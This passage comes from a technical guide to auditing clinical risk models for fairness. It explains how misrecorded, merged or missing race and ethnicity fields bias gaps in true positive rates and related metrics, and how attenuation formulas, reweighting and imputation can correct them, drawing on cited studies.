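When a site's data look odd, the auditor should ask for a copy of its registration form and watch how staff use it. Estimating race from patients' names and addresses can also help identify sites with implausible records. But these checks mainly catch faults that affect many patients at once. Ten practices accounted for 28.4% of the Hispanic patients wrongly listed as non-Hispanic, and the rest came from the other 1,280 practices, where the counts may look normal. To find errors like those, the auditor has to ask patients or link their records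 to a better source.

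## Calculating how misrecorded groups change a fairness metric

An auditor who knows how often the demographic field is wrong can calculate the effect on the gap between groups with simple arithmetic. If there are two groups and the errors are unrelated to the model's predictions, the recorded groups look more alike than the real ones, so the measured gap understates any real gap. If the errors depend on the predictions, the measured gap can be smaller or larger than the real one, reverse its direction, or appear where no real gap exists. The size of the effect also depends on the group's size and the metric.

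### The attenuation formula

The true positive rate uses only patients who have the outcome, so the calculation can exclude everyone else. Let $t_1$ and $t_0$ be the real true positive rates of groups 1 and 0, and let $t_1^{*}$ and $t_0^{*}$ be the rates that an auditor calculates from the recorded groups. Among patients with the outcome, let $p_1$ be the share of those recorded in group 1 who truly belong to it, and $p_0$ the same share for group 0. Both are predictive values for these patients only.

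Recorded group 1 is a mixture of real members and misplaced members of group 0. Assume that the error does not depend on the prediction, given a patient's real group and outcome. The model then flags the misplaced patients at group 0's usual rate, and each recorded rate is a weighted average of the two real ones:

$$t_1^{*}=p_1t_1+(1-p_1)t_0, \qquad t_0^{*}=p_0t_0+(1-p_0)t_1.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

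$$t_0^{*}-t_1^{*}=(p_1+p_0-1)(t_0-t_1).$$

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves an equivalent result for developers training a fair model with unreliable group labels. They can use it to calculate how much to tighten their limit on the gap. If a hospital will accept a gap of 5 points and $p_1+p_0-1$ is 0.74, the gap between the recorded groups must be no more than 3.7 points.

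The factor $p_1+p_0-1$ is also the difference between the two recorded groups in the share of patients who really belong to group 1. It is 1 if the records are perfect and 0 if they contain no information about group membership. It is negative only if real members of group 1 are more common in recorded group 0 than in recorded group 1, which would suggest someone had swapped the labels. So, apart from chance, this kind of error cannot create a gap between two groups and will almost never reverse one.

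The worked example had 20,000 patients with the outcome, 1,000 of them in group 1, and real true positive rates of 70% and 80%. For realistic error rates, *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites an older validation study by Klinger and colleagues, in which health records had a sensitivity of 70.9% for Black patients and correctly excluded 98.8% of other patients (the specificity). Applying those rates to the example gives these counts:

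| | Really in group 1 | Really in group 0 | Total | Flagged | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in group 1 | 709 | 228 | 937 | 679 | 72.4% |
| Recorded in group 0 | 291 | 18,772 | 19,063 | 15,221 | 79.8% |

Here $p_1$ is 709/937, or 0.757, and $p_0$ is 18,772/19,063, or 0.985. The factor is 0.741, so the real 10-point gap appears as 7.4 points. Nearly all of the reduction comes from recorded group 1, because its 228 misplaced patients are about a quarter of the group, while the 291 in recorded group 0 are only 1.5% of that group.

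The usual 95% confidence interval for the observed gap runs from 4.5 to 10.3 points, which only just includes the true gap. With ten times as many patients, the interval would run from 6.5 to 8.3 and exclude it, so a larger audit with the same faulty field would make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Why small groups suffer most

Even at a low error rate, people wrongly recorded as members of a small group can outnumber its correctly recorded members, as happened with Pacific Islanders in the primary care linkage study. Here the specificity is 98.8%, so 1.2% of patients outside group 1 are wrongly recorded as members. If group 1 is only 1% of the patients with the outcome, the hospital correctly records 142 of its 200 members and wrongly adds 238 others, so the 10-point gap appears as 3.7 points.

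The table shows the same real gap of 10 points for groups of different sizes. The last column uses the sensitivity (83.8%) and specificity (99.8%) that Klinger and colleagues found for Hispanic patients.

| Group 1's share of patients with the outcome | Share of recorded group 1 who belong there | Apparent gap | Apparent gap with the Hispanic error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 8.7 points | 9.5 points |
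| 5% | 76% | 7.4 points | 9.5 points |
| 1% | 37% | 3.7 points | 8.1 points |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.6 points | 3.0 points |

An auditor with a limited budget for cleaning data can use the formula to decide which errors to fix. For a group that makes up 1% of patients with the outcome, finding every missing member would raise the apparent gap from 3.7 to only 4.6 points, while cutting the rate of wrongly added patients from 1.2% to 0.2% would raise it to 7.8. If the two groups are the same size, finding every missing member would raise the apparent gap from 7.6 to 9.9 points, and removing most of the wrongly added patients would barely change it.

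### When the error depends on the prediction

The formula fails if the chance of a wrong entry differs between patients the model flagged and patients it missed, as in the earlier example where care managers correct records only for flagged patients. Suppose the real true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so there is no gap. Staff recorded the group correctly for 90% of the flagged patients in group 1 but only 60% of the missed ones, and made no errors in group 0.

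The model flagged 800 of group 1's 1,000 patients with the outcome and missed 200. The records list 720 of the flagged patients and 120 of the missed ones as group 1, so the auditor calculates a rate of 720/840, or 86%. Group 0's rate stays at about 80%. The audit therefore shows a 6-point gap in favor of group 1 that is due entirely to misrecorded groups.

If no members of group 0 enter recorded group 1, the distortion depends only on the ratio of the two accuracy rates. With $s_F$ for the share of flagged members whom staff record correctly and $s_M$ for the share of missed members,

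$$\frac{t_1^{*}}{1-t_1^{*}}=\frac{s_F}{s_M}\times\frac{t_1}{1-t_1}.$$

In the example, the odds rise from 4 to 6 because they are multiplied by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If staff had recorded only 60% of both kinds of patient correctly, the group would have lost 40% of its members but its rate would have stayed at 80%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the records distort the metric. The records in this example capture 84% of group 1, compared with 70.9% in the earlier one, yet only the more accurate records produce a false gap.

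The same pattern of errors can also hide a real gap. If group 1's real rate is 70%, it appears as 78%, and a 10-point gap shrinks to 1.8 points. Errors in the opposite direction make the model look worse. Suppose missed patients tend to arrive later as emergencies and staff ask about race again then, so the records are right for 90% of missed patients and 60% of flagged ones. Two groups with equal rates of 80% would then appear to have rates of 73% and 80%.

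Errors in recorded race can depend on a model's predictions even when nobody acts on those predictions. Patients with few past visits may have low risk scores because the model has little data on them, and their recorded race may be wrong because staff have had few chances to correct it. The link is more direct when the model uses recorded race as an input, because a wrong entry can change the prediction. An auditor should therefore treat the attenuation formula as a starting point and, where possible, measure the accuracy of recorded race separately for flagged and missed patients.

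### Which patients matter for each metric

The same formula works for other metrics, but the auditor has to calculate $p_1$ and $p_0$ among the patients whom the metric actually compares.

| Metric | Calculate $p_1$ and $p_0$ among | The formula holds if, within each real group of these patients, errors are unrelated to |
|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rate | All patients | The prediction |
| True positive rate | Patients with the outcome | The prediction |
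| False positive rate | Patients without the outcome | The prediction |
| Positive predictive value | Flagged patients | The outcome |
| Calibration at a given score | Patients with that score | The outcome |

Errors in one demographic field can shrink the gaps in two fairness metrics by different amounts. Suppose that group 1 makes up 5% of the patients with the outcome but only 2.5% of those without it, because its members are at higher risk. If the field identifies group 1 with a sensitivity of 70.9% and a specificity of 98.8% in both sets of patients, a 10-point gap in true positive rates appears as 7.4 points, and a 10-point gap in false positive rates appears as 5.9. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the groups differ more in missed cases than in false alarms.

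An error that depends on the outcome also affects each metric differently. In the primary care linkage study, Pacific Islanders with diabetes were more likely than those without it to have a correct entry. This would not by itself invalidate the formula for the true positive rate, which uses only patients with the outcome, but it could easily distort the positive predictive value. Suppose that a quarter of the flagged patients in each group have the outcome, and that staff record the correct group for 90% of group 1's flagged patients with the outcome and 70% of those without it. If nobody in group 0 has a wrong entry, group 1's positive predictive value appears to be 30% instead of 25%.

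### Three or more groups

With more groups, each recorded group's rate is a weighted average of the real rates of everyone in it:

$$t_j^{*}=\sum_k P(A=k \mid A^{*}=j, Y=1)\,t_k.$$

The reassuring result for two groups does not carry over to three. Suppose that groups 0 and 1 both have a true positive rate of 80% and group 2 has a rate of 50%. If a fifth of the people recorded in group 1 belong to group 2, group 1's rate appears to be 74%. The audit then shows a 6-point gap between groups 0 and 1, although their true rates are equal and the recording errors are unrelated to the model's predictions.

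Recording errors can also make the wrong group appear worst off. Suppose the true rates are 80% in group 0, 70% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Suppose also that only 18% of the people recorded in group 2 belong there, as was true of people recorded as Pacific Islanders in the linkage study, and that the rest belong to group 0. Group 2's rate then appears to be about 75%, which is above group 1's 70%, so a hospital would focus on group 1.

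*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) derives the same kind of weighted average for regression models. The paper also proves that misrecording cannot increase the total spread between groups if each recorded group keeps its real size and errors between any two groups are equally common in both directions. Even then, the gap between two particular groups can grow, as in the example with the false 6-point gap.

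They tested the effect on car insurance prices with data on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who had stated their race when they registered. They assigned each voter the average price for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They then compared prices between racial groups, once using stated race and once using race estimated from names and addresses. The table shows how much higher each group's monthly price was than that of White voters.

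| Group | Stated race | Effect of mixing groups alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The errors widened the Black-White price gap by 29%. They would have shrunk it by about a third if they had been unrelated to price within each group, but both the errors and the prices depended on ZIP code. A White voter in a largely Black ZIP code is more likely to be labeled Black, and will also count as paying more if prices there are high. After adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by estimated race ($2.27) than by stated race ($1.74).

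These results concern prices and race as estimated by researchers. But the same thing could easily happen in an audit of a model's errors that uses race as recorded by a hospital system, if some clinics both keep worse records and treat patients for whom the model performs badly. An auditor who assumes that bad records always make a gap look smaller could then report an exaggerated gap as a cautious estimate.

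### Merged groups and "Other"

A correct entry can still be too broad. Suppose the true positive rate is 75% for both White and "Asian" patients, but the "Asian" figure averages 60% for one Asian group and 90% for another of equal size. An audit would show no gap. If the first group were three times as large as the second, the "Asian" rate would be 67.5% and the audit would show a gap, even though neither group's rate had changed. Two hospitals that use the same model can therefore get different audit results because their "Asian" patients come from different communities.

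*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) measured how much these broad categories hide differences in how well risk scores perform. It used data from 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital where patients could choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". The study compared 26 narrow groups within four broad ones, using five risk scores, including two that clinicians already use, and three outcomes: admission to the hospital, death or a rapid transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

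For the three machine learning models, the researchers calculated how much performance varied between the four broad groups and how much it varied, on average, between the narrow groups inside them. The variation inside the broad groups was larger in nine of the 12 combinations of outcome and metric, and in some it was more than twice as large. Small groups produce noisier estimates, so the researchers repeated the comparison after shrinking the broad groups to a similar size, and the result held.

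Brazilian patients, for example, count as White in this hospital's data. They were admitted less often than White patients overall, and the admission model missed a larger share of those who were admitted. An audit that used only the broad categories would not have shown these differences, because only 820 of the 126,000 White patients identified as Brazilian.

Some of this variation does not show that the models were unfair, because the narrow groups had each outcome at different rates, and that alone can change several of the metrics. The data also came from one hospital, and 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients gave only a broad category. Still, this is strong evidence for the basic problem because it is based on the errors of actual models and on patients' self-reported race. Merging all non-White patients into one group could hide even more variation. *Reliable fairness auditing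 with semi-supervised inference* (2025) merged 27% of patients this way in an audit of a model that identifies depression from health records.

Small hospitals sometimes have to merge groups because a separate rate for 15 patients would be almost meaningless. An auditor can still list the groups in each merged category and report how many patients with the outcome come from each, which at least shows whose results dominate the average.

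"Other" is harder to interpret, because it mixes people from small groups with people whom staff failed to classify. In *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024) built four models to predict readmission after surgery for 112,077 patients. The national surgical registry they used listed 5.6% of the patients as "other" and did not record a race for another 18%. The study applied the 80% rule, a test from US employment law that compares how often two groups receive a favorable prediction. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review by Ahmed (2026), reports that only the "other" group failed the test.

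Lucas and colleagues also found significant differences in error rates between the race groups, so passing the 80% rule did not mean the models worked equally well for Black and White patients. Ahmed notes that the "other" group may have included patients whose race was recorded incorrectly or was not self-reported. It is therefore unclear which patients, if any, the models were treating unfairly.

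The "other" group had the lowest false positive rate in every model. Mixing in White and Black patients at their groups' usual rates could not have produced this result, because the weighted average of those patients' rates would lie between the White and Black rates. Either some of the smaller groups inside "other" had very low rates, or the patients whom staff misclassified differed from the rest of their groups. If the smaller groups explain the result, misclassification probably made them look more similar to other patients than they were.

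### Maternal complications in Florida

In real records, the effect of misclassification can range from small to large. Reid, Obure and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, linked Florida hospital records to birth certificates, on which mothers report their own race and ethnicity. The statewide analysis covered 727,079 births from 2016 to 2019. They calculated the rate of severe maternal morbidity (life-threatening complications of childbirth) first with the hospitals' race and ethnicity entries and then with those on the birth certificates.

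| Group | Sensitivity of hospital records | Predictive value | Complication rate, hospital records | Complication rate, birth certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.7% | 89.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Black | 91.8% | 95.7% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Hispanic | 80.8% | 91.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.3% | 85.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 28.2% | 25.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

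For the four larger groups, the rates hardly changed. Hospitals failed to identify 43% of Asian and Pacific Islander mothers, but those they did identify had a similar rate of complications. The number of cases was much less reliable, falling from 391 to 254. A hospital that used the recorded number to plan a new service would have planned for too few patients.

The rate of severe complications among American Indian and Alaska Native mothers was nearly twice as high in hospital records (20 cases among 901 births) as in birth certificates (10 among 805). According to the hospital records, these mothers were 1.77 times as likely as White mothers to have severe complications (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.73), but the ratio was 1.00 according to the birth certificates (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.86). An analyst with only the hospital records would therefore have reported a statistically significant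 gap that does not appear in the birth certificates, which are the better data.

Mixing alone can't explain the increase. Black mothers had the highest true rate, about 2.2%, but even if every mislabeled mother had been Black, the weighted average would have been only about 2.0%. With so few cases, chance could account for the rest, or errors may have been more common among mothers with complications.

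Records at individual hospitals were less accurate than the statewide results suggest. Across 97 hospitals, the median sensitivity for Hispanic mothers was 73.6%, and in a quarter of the hospitals it was below 57.7%. The researchers could compare complication rates at only 39 hospitals, because the others had too few cases. At those 39, the error in the complication rate for Hispanic mothers varied widely, and the records were more likely to understate the rate than to overstate it. Errors at different hospitals can cancel out in a statewide average, but a hospital that audits its model using only its own records doesn't get that benefit.

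The true amount of misclassification may be higher, because the study left out 13,743 multiracial mothers, who could not be identified as multiracial in the hospital records. Bad records have distorted health comparisons outside Florida too. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues cite a Scottish study in which poor ethnicity data hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers.

Both studies concern differences in health, not in a model's errors. Few studies have directly tested how wrong demographic records change a clinical model's measured error rates, and recent work has not filled this gap. The closest study from 2025 or 2026 is the one on insurance prices. *False Confidence* (2026) audited a model that outlines neck bones in MRI scans, but it examined faulty reference outlines, not faulty demographic data. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets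 Noisy Protected Attributes*, measured gaps in error rates while adding errors to people's recorded sex. But they aimed to compare 14 ways of training a model, and artificial errors may not resemble those registration clerks make.

A hospital that already has both recorded and self-identified race for the same patients could test the effect of misrecorded race directly by running its audit twice, once with each. Until more hospitals do this, auditors have to rely mostly on the arithmetic, with inputs suggested by studies like the one in Florida.

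### Correcting the gap

If the auditor knows $p_1$ and $p_0$, and the error does not depend on the prediction, the auditor can correct the observed gap by dividing it by $p_1+p_0-1$. In the worked example, dividing 7.4 by 0.741 gives the real gap of 10 points.

The shares $p_1$ and $p_0$ must come from patients with the outcome. Suppose that group 1 is 5% of those patients but 3% of all patients. An auditor who calculated the shares from all patients would get a factor of 0.64, and the corrected gap would be too large, at 11.6 points.

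Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the group's size in this way, so an auditor may prefer to correct the counts. Let $N$ be the number of patients with the outcome, $N_1^{*}$ the number recorded in group 1, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The real number in group 1 is

$$N_1=\frac{N_1^{*}-(1-c)N}{s+c-1}.$$

The formula subtracts the patients the hospital would have added by mistake if everyone were in group 0, then scales up the remainder. In the example, $(937-240)/0.697$ gives 1,000 patients. The same calculation for flagged patients, $(678.7-190.8)/0.697$, gives 700, so the corrected true positive rate is 70%.

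*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends this method to several groups. The researchers arrange the error rates in a matrix with a row for each actual group and a column for each recorded group, then use its inverse to correct the numerator and denominator of each metric separately. This also works for metrics such as the positive predictive value. The method assumes that the records are right for more than half of each group, which guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. Florida's hospital records do not meet this condition for American Indian and Alaska Native mothers.

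Correcting the gap also widens its confidence interval, because dividing by a number below 1 enlarges both the estimate and the interval. The interval for the observed gap ran from 4.5 to 10.3 points, so the corrected interval runs from 6.1 to 13.9. With perfect records, the interval would have run from about 7 to 13. The auditor would need about 1.8 times as many patients to reach that precision with the misrecorded groups. Lamy and colleagues also note that noisier group labels require larger samples.

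The loss of precision is much worse for a small group. If group 1 is 1% of the patients with the outcome, perfect records would give an interval from 3.6 to 16.4 points, which clearly shows a gap. With the faulty records, the corrected interval runs from -1.6 to 21.6 points. The corrected estimate is still 10 points on average, but the audit can no longer distinguish a very large gap from no gap.

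These intervals treat the error rates as exact, but an auditor usually has to estimate them from a sample. If the auditor checked 100 patients with the outcome in each recorded group, the interval in the main example would widen slightly, to about 5.9 to 14.1 points. A much smaller sample would widen it more. Error rates borrowed from another hospital can be badly wrong. In the example with the 1% group, 379 patients are recorded in group 1. With a borrowed specificity of 98%, the auditor would expect about 400 patients there by mistake alone, so the formula would give a negative number of real members, which is obviously wrong. A borrowed specificity of 98.5% would give a plausible number that was still far too low.

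A correction can also fail without any warning if the error depends on the prediction. In the example where both real rates were 80%, an auditor who applied the overall sensitivity of 84% to everyone would still get a rate of 86% for group 1, so the false gap would remain after the correction. The auditor would need to use 90% for flagged patients and 60% for missed ones, which gives 720/0.9 = 800 flagged and 120/0.6 = 200 missed, and so the correct rate of 80%. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) derives a similar correction for the positive prediction rate.

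An auditor who does not know how the errors relate to the prediction can still calculate a worst-case limit on how far a group's rate is off. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a recorded group is the same size as the real one, its rate can differ from the real rate by no more than the share of members who are misrecorded. For example, if 30% of group 1's patients with the outcome are misrecorded and the group's recorded true positive rate is 72%, the real rate could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. That range is too wide to settle most questions about fairness, but it requires no assumption about why the errors occurred. If only 3% of those patients were misrecorded, the range would be 69% to 75%, narrow enough to be useful.

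## Auditing when the demographic field is blank

A blank demographic field leaves a patient out of every group, rather than putting them in the wrong one as an incorrect entry does. The auditor has to decide how to handle the blanks before calculating a gap between groups, and that decision can matter even when few fields are blank.

Suppose 5,000 patients have the outcome, and each belongs to one of two groups. The records place 800 in group 1, of whom the model flagged 600, and 4,000 in group 0, of whom it flagged 3,200. The field is blank for the other 200, of whom the model flagged 120 and missed 80. The table gives the true positive rates under five approaches, assuming all existing entries are correct.

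| Approach | What the auditor has to assume | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the blanks | Within each group, the model flags patients with and without a blank at the same rate | 75.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 points |
| Report "Unknown" as its own group | The same, if the auditor treats the gap as the real one | 75.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 points |
| Reweight the recorded patients | Among patients with the same outcome and prediction, blanks are unrelated to group | 74.1% | 79.3% | 5.1 points |
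| Impute the missing group | The same as for reweighting | 74.1% | 79.3% | 5.1 points |
| Calculate bounds | Nothing about the blanks | 68.2% to 78.3% | 78.4% to 80.6% | 0.2 to 12.4 points |

Adding an "Unknown" group leaves the other two groups' rates unchanged but shows that the model flagged only 60% of the patients with a blank field. Reweighting gives extra weight to patients with a recorded group so that they also represent similar patients with a blank field. Staff recorded a group for 3,800 of the 3,920 flagged patients, so each of those 3,800 counts as 1.03 patients. They recorded a group for 1,000 of the 1,080 missed patients, so each of those 1,000 counts as 1.08.

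Imputation, which fills each blank with an estimate, gives the same result as reweighting here because both use only the outcome and prediction and make the same assumption. An auditor therefore learns very little from finding that the two agree.

The data are compatible with almost no gap or a gap of more than 12 points, even though only 4% of the fields are blank and four of the five approaches give a gap of about 5 points.

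### When it is safe to drop the blanks

Complete-case analysis gives the right true positive rate for a group if its flagged and missed patients with the outcome are equally likely to have a blank. In the notation used earlier, the condition is

$$P(M=1 \mid A=a, Y=1, \hat{Y}=1)=P(M=1 \mid A=a, Y=1, \hat{Y}=0).$$

An audit that drops records with a blank race field can still be accurate when the blanks are not random. Suppose half of group 1 declines to state a race, compared with 5% of group 0. The blanks then depend on the missing value itself, which is usually the hardest case. But if, within each group, the model flags the same share of true cases among those who decline as among those who answer, both true positive rates are still correct. The estimate for group 1 is less precise because the auditor loses half of that group's data.

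Blanks can distort an audit even when the model's prediction fully explains them. Suppose 1,000 members of a group have the outcome, the model flags 700 of them, and staff have recorded group membership for only half of the flagged patients and half of the missed ones. Care managers then phone all 700 flagged patients and fill in their blanks. The remaining blanks all belong to patients the model missed, so an audit that drops incomplete records keeps all 700 flagged patients but only 150 of the 300 missed ones. The true positive rate then appears to be 82% instead of 70%.

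The same blanks can distort one metric and leave another correct.

| Within each group, whether a field is blank depends on | Positive prediction rate | True and false positive rates | Positive predictive value and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the outcome nor the flag | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The outcome only | Biased | Correct | Biased |
| The flag only | Biased | Biased | Correct |
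| Both | Usually biased | Usually biased | Usually biased |

If staff ask about race more often when a patient falls ill, the auditor can trust the true positive rate more than the positive predictive value. If they ask only when the model flags a patient, the reverse is true.

The error from dropping records can be large. *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* tested several ways to estimate how accurate a classifier would be in use. The classifier was right 77% of the time on average, but in one of three scenarios complete-case analysis was off by up to 25 points. The paper warns that developers cannot detect such an error while training the model.

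Researchers rarely state which assumption they make. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of clinical machine learning papers in which 65% mentioned missing data, but fewer than 10% reported their assumptions about it. Only 24% analyzed how their handling of it affected their conclusions.

### Comparing blank and filled records

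An auditor can test some of these assumptions by comparing patients whose field is blank with those whose field is filled in. For the true positive rate, the most useful comparison is how often the model flagged patients who had the outcome. If dropping the blanks were safe for both groups in the example, the patients with blanks would be a mixture of typical members of each group, and the model would have flagged between 75% and 80% of those with the outcome. It flagged 60% (confidence interval about 53% to 67%), so the complete-case rate must be too high for at least one group.

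A blank group can also pass this test when the assumption is false. Suppose the model had flagged 78% of the 200 patients, which is between the two recorded rates. The 200 could still be made up of 160 members of group 0, flagged at a rate of 82.5%, and 40 members of group 1, flagged at a rate of 60%.

The auditor should also compare how often patients with and without an entry have the outcome. In the primary care linkage study, White patients with a blank field were much less likely to have a diabetes diagnosis than those with an entry. A difference like that makes the positive predictive value suspect. The auditor should then compare predictions among patients with the same outcome, since healthier patients will get fewer flags anyway. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) raises a related problem with records that lack other information,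 where a gap in favorable outcomes can look smaller just because such outcomes are rarer for both groups.

The auditor should count blanks by site and by month. If most come from two clinics that lost data in a file transfer, dropping those records is probably harmless, provided the model performs similarly for patients at other clinics. If the blanks are concentrated in the emergency department, the patients with blanks are likely to differ from the rest. The auditor can also repeat the audit using only sites with almost no blanks. A very different performance gap between groups at those sites would be a warning that the blanks may be distorting the audit, although it could also reflect a difference between the sites' patients.

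None of these comparisons can rule out that whether the field is blank depends on the missing value. In the example, among patients with a blank field, all 80 who were missed could belong to group 1 and all 120 who were flagged to group 0, or the other way round. The real gap would be 12.4 points in the first case and 0.2 in the second. But the auditor would have the same data in both cases, so every comparison of predictions, outcomes or sites would give the same result.

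Knowing how the blanks arose can help an auditor. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, to determine which quantities an analyst can recover from incomplete data. An auditor could draw one after watching staff at registration, with an arrow from the model's flag to the blank field if staff call flagged patients. The conclusions depend on the graph being correct, and Goel and colleagues say that their results assume the graph is known. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* that values staff fill in later can also reveal mechanisms that a single extract hides.

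### What weights can correct

Reweighting works well if the auditor knows what the blanks depend on and has recorded it. Suppose 1,000 members of group 1 have the outcome, of whom 600 have a regular doctor and 400 arrive as emergencies. The model flags 80% of the patients with a regular doctor and 55% of the emergency patients, for an overall rate of 70%. Staff record race for 90% of patients with a regular doctor but only 50% of emergency patients. Dropping patients with no recorded race gives 73.2%, because it removes more of the emergency patients, whom the model flags less often. Counting each remaining emergency patient twice and each of the others 1.11 times gives the correct 70%.

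In *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, Zhang and Long (2021) applied this method to the gap between two groups in average prediction error. They proved an upper limit on how far an estimate from complete records could be from the truth. One part of the limit measures how much the weighted records still differ from the full population, and it disappears if the weights are correct. The other part shrinks as the number of complete records in the smaller group grows, but more data cannot make up for wrong weights.

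In practice the limit can be loose. In one simulation with 50,000 people in each group, it allowed a gap anywhere from 0 to 25 points, and the true gap was about 13.

They also tested weights on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict rearrest within two years, deleted some values, and compared the estimated gap between men and women with the gap in complete data. The table shows the average error over 100 repeats, in percentage points.

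| How the values went missing | No weights | Weights from logistic regression | Correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Explained by observed data | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Dependent on the missing values | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

Weighting helped when observed data explained why values were missing, but it barely helped when whether a value was missing depended on the value itself. Only the correct weights did better in that second case, and an auditor wouldn't know them in a real audit. Badly estimated weights can also be worse than none. When Zhang and Long estimated them with a support vector machine, a common classification method, the average error in the first case rose from 1.5 to 46.5 points. In a second dataset, from 649 people in an Alzheimer's study, the reason values were missing made little difference.

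These experiments deleted outcomes and other features but kept everyone's group, so the researchers could adjust the weights for group. An auditor with blank race fields cannot do that, because the unrecorded patients' groups are unknown. In the example above, suppose staff record race for half of all emergency patients but for only 30% of those in group 1. The auditor can see only the overall figure and still counts each recorded emergency patient twice. The estimate for group 1 is then 72.9%, closer than the 75.5% from dropping the blanks but still almost 3 points too high.

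### Imputing a group from clinical data

To impute race, an auditor can train a second model on patients whose race is recorded, then use it to estimate the race of the rest. The model's inputs could include diagnoses, test results, insurance, names and addresses.

Clinical details may be weak clues to a patient's race. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, examined whether intensive care staff tested sepsis patients' blood for lactate, a sign of severe illness, on the first day. The odds of being tested were 1.19 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and Asian and Hispanic patients did not clearly differ from White patients. So knowing whether a patient was tested would help very little in guessing the patient's race. A model that combined hundreds of such clues would do better, but it might partly learn how staff treat each group.

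The auditor should draw each patient's missing group at random from the estimated probabilities, repeat this several times and average the results. Statisticians call this multiple imputation. It is better than assigning each patient to the most likely group, which would put almost every patient with a blank field in group 0 if group 1 makes up a sixth of patients and the clues are weak.

The second model also needs the outcome and the audited model's prediction as inputs. Suppose half of all fields are blank and the auditor assigns groups without using the prediction or anything related to it. The imputed members of both groups will then have the same true positive rate, and the overall gap will be half its real size. Including the prediction fixes this, but the second model learns the relationship between race and prediction only from patients whose race is recorded, so the imputed patients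 provide no independent evidence about the gap.

Jeanselme and colleagues studied how imputation affects fairness when laboratory results are missing and the patient's group is known. They predicted death within about a week from 67 laboratory tests in the records of 36,296 intensive care patients, and assumed the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients at highest risk. One version of the model filled each missing result with the average for all patients, and another used the average for the patient's own group.

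The two versions were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk. But the model missed a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients when it used the overall average, and a larger share when it used group averages. An audit could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which group the model served worse, depending on the choice of average, which many papers barely describe.

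Filling in missing values with a group's average can be less accurate than using the average for all patients if staff test only certain patients, even though it seems more careful. Suppose doctors mostly weigh patients who look heavy. A group's recorded average might be 90 kg, the average for all patients 80 kg, and the real average for the group's unweighed members 75 kg, which is closer to the overall average. Jeanselme and colleagues proved that no one can tell from the recorded data which average is better, because that depends on why values are missing.

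In one set of simulations, values were missing because of poor access to care, because of testing guidelines designed for other patients, or because doctors tested only those they expected to have abnormal results. The imputation method that produced the smallest gap was different for each cause.

Since no method is best in every case, the researchers recommend trying several and reporting how the conclusions change. But conclusions can also change for reasons unrelated to missing data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) used US census survey data to compare several ways of making a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed which one the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Keeping all the labels but changing the random seed, and with it the sampled data, changed the recommendation in 53.8%.

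An auditor who blames missing data for a changed recommendation should first check how often the recommendation changes even when no data are missing. Tomar kept the true labels to measure gaps, so the study does not show that auditors can measure a gap accurately without them.

### Gaps that look like zeros

Reweighting and imputation both rely on the rest of the record, which can have gaps of its own. A US county may have data on mental health treatment covered by public insurance but not by private insurance. A privately insured patient's record then shows zero treatments, and an analyst cannot tell this from a true zero. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies how such gaps affect risk models.

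Researchers replaced some values with zeros for one group at a time and trained models on the result. In theory, this could make a model select the affected group more often or less often. In census data, hiding education or working hours consistently made the model select fewer members of that group as likely high earners. In criminal records, hiding prior convictions similarly made the model rate fewer members of the affected group as high-risk.

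Standard methods for missing data did not reliably help. Multiple imputation on the criminal records reversed the disparity because it replaced many true zeros with positive numbers. Dropping every record with a zero let the model learn the correct relationship between convictions and risk, but the zeros that remained at prediction time still worsened the disparity.

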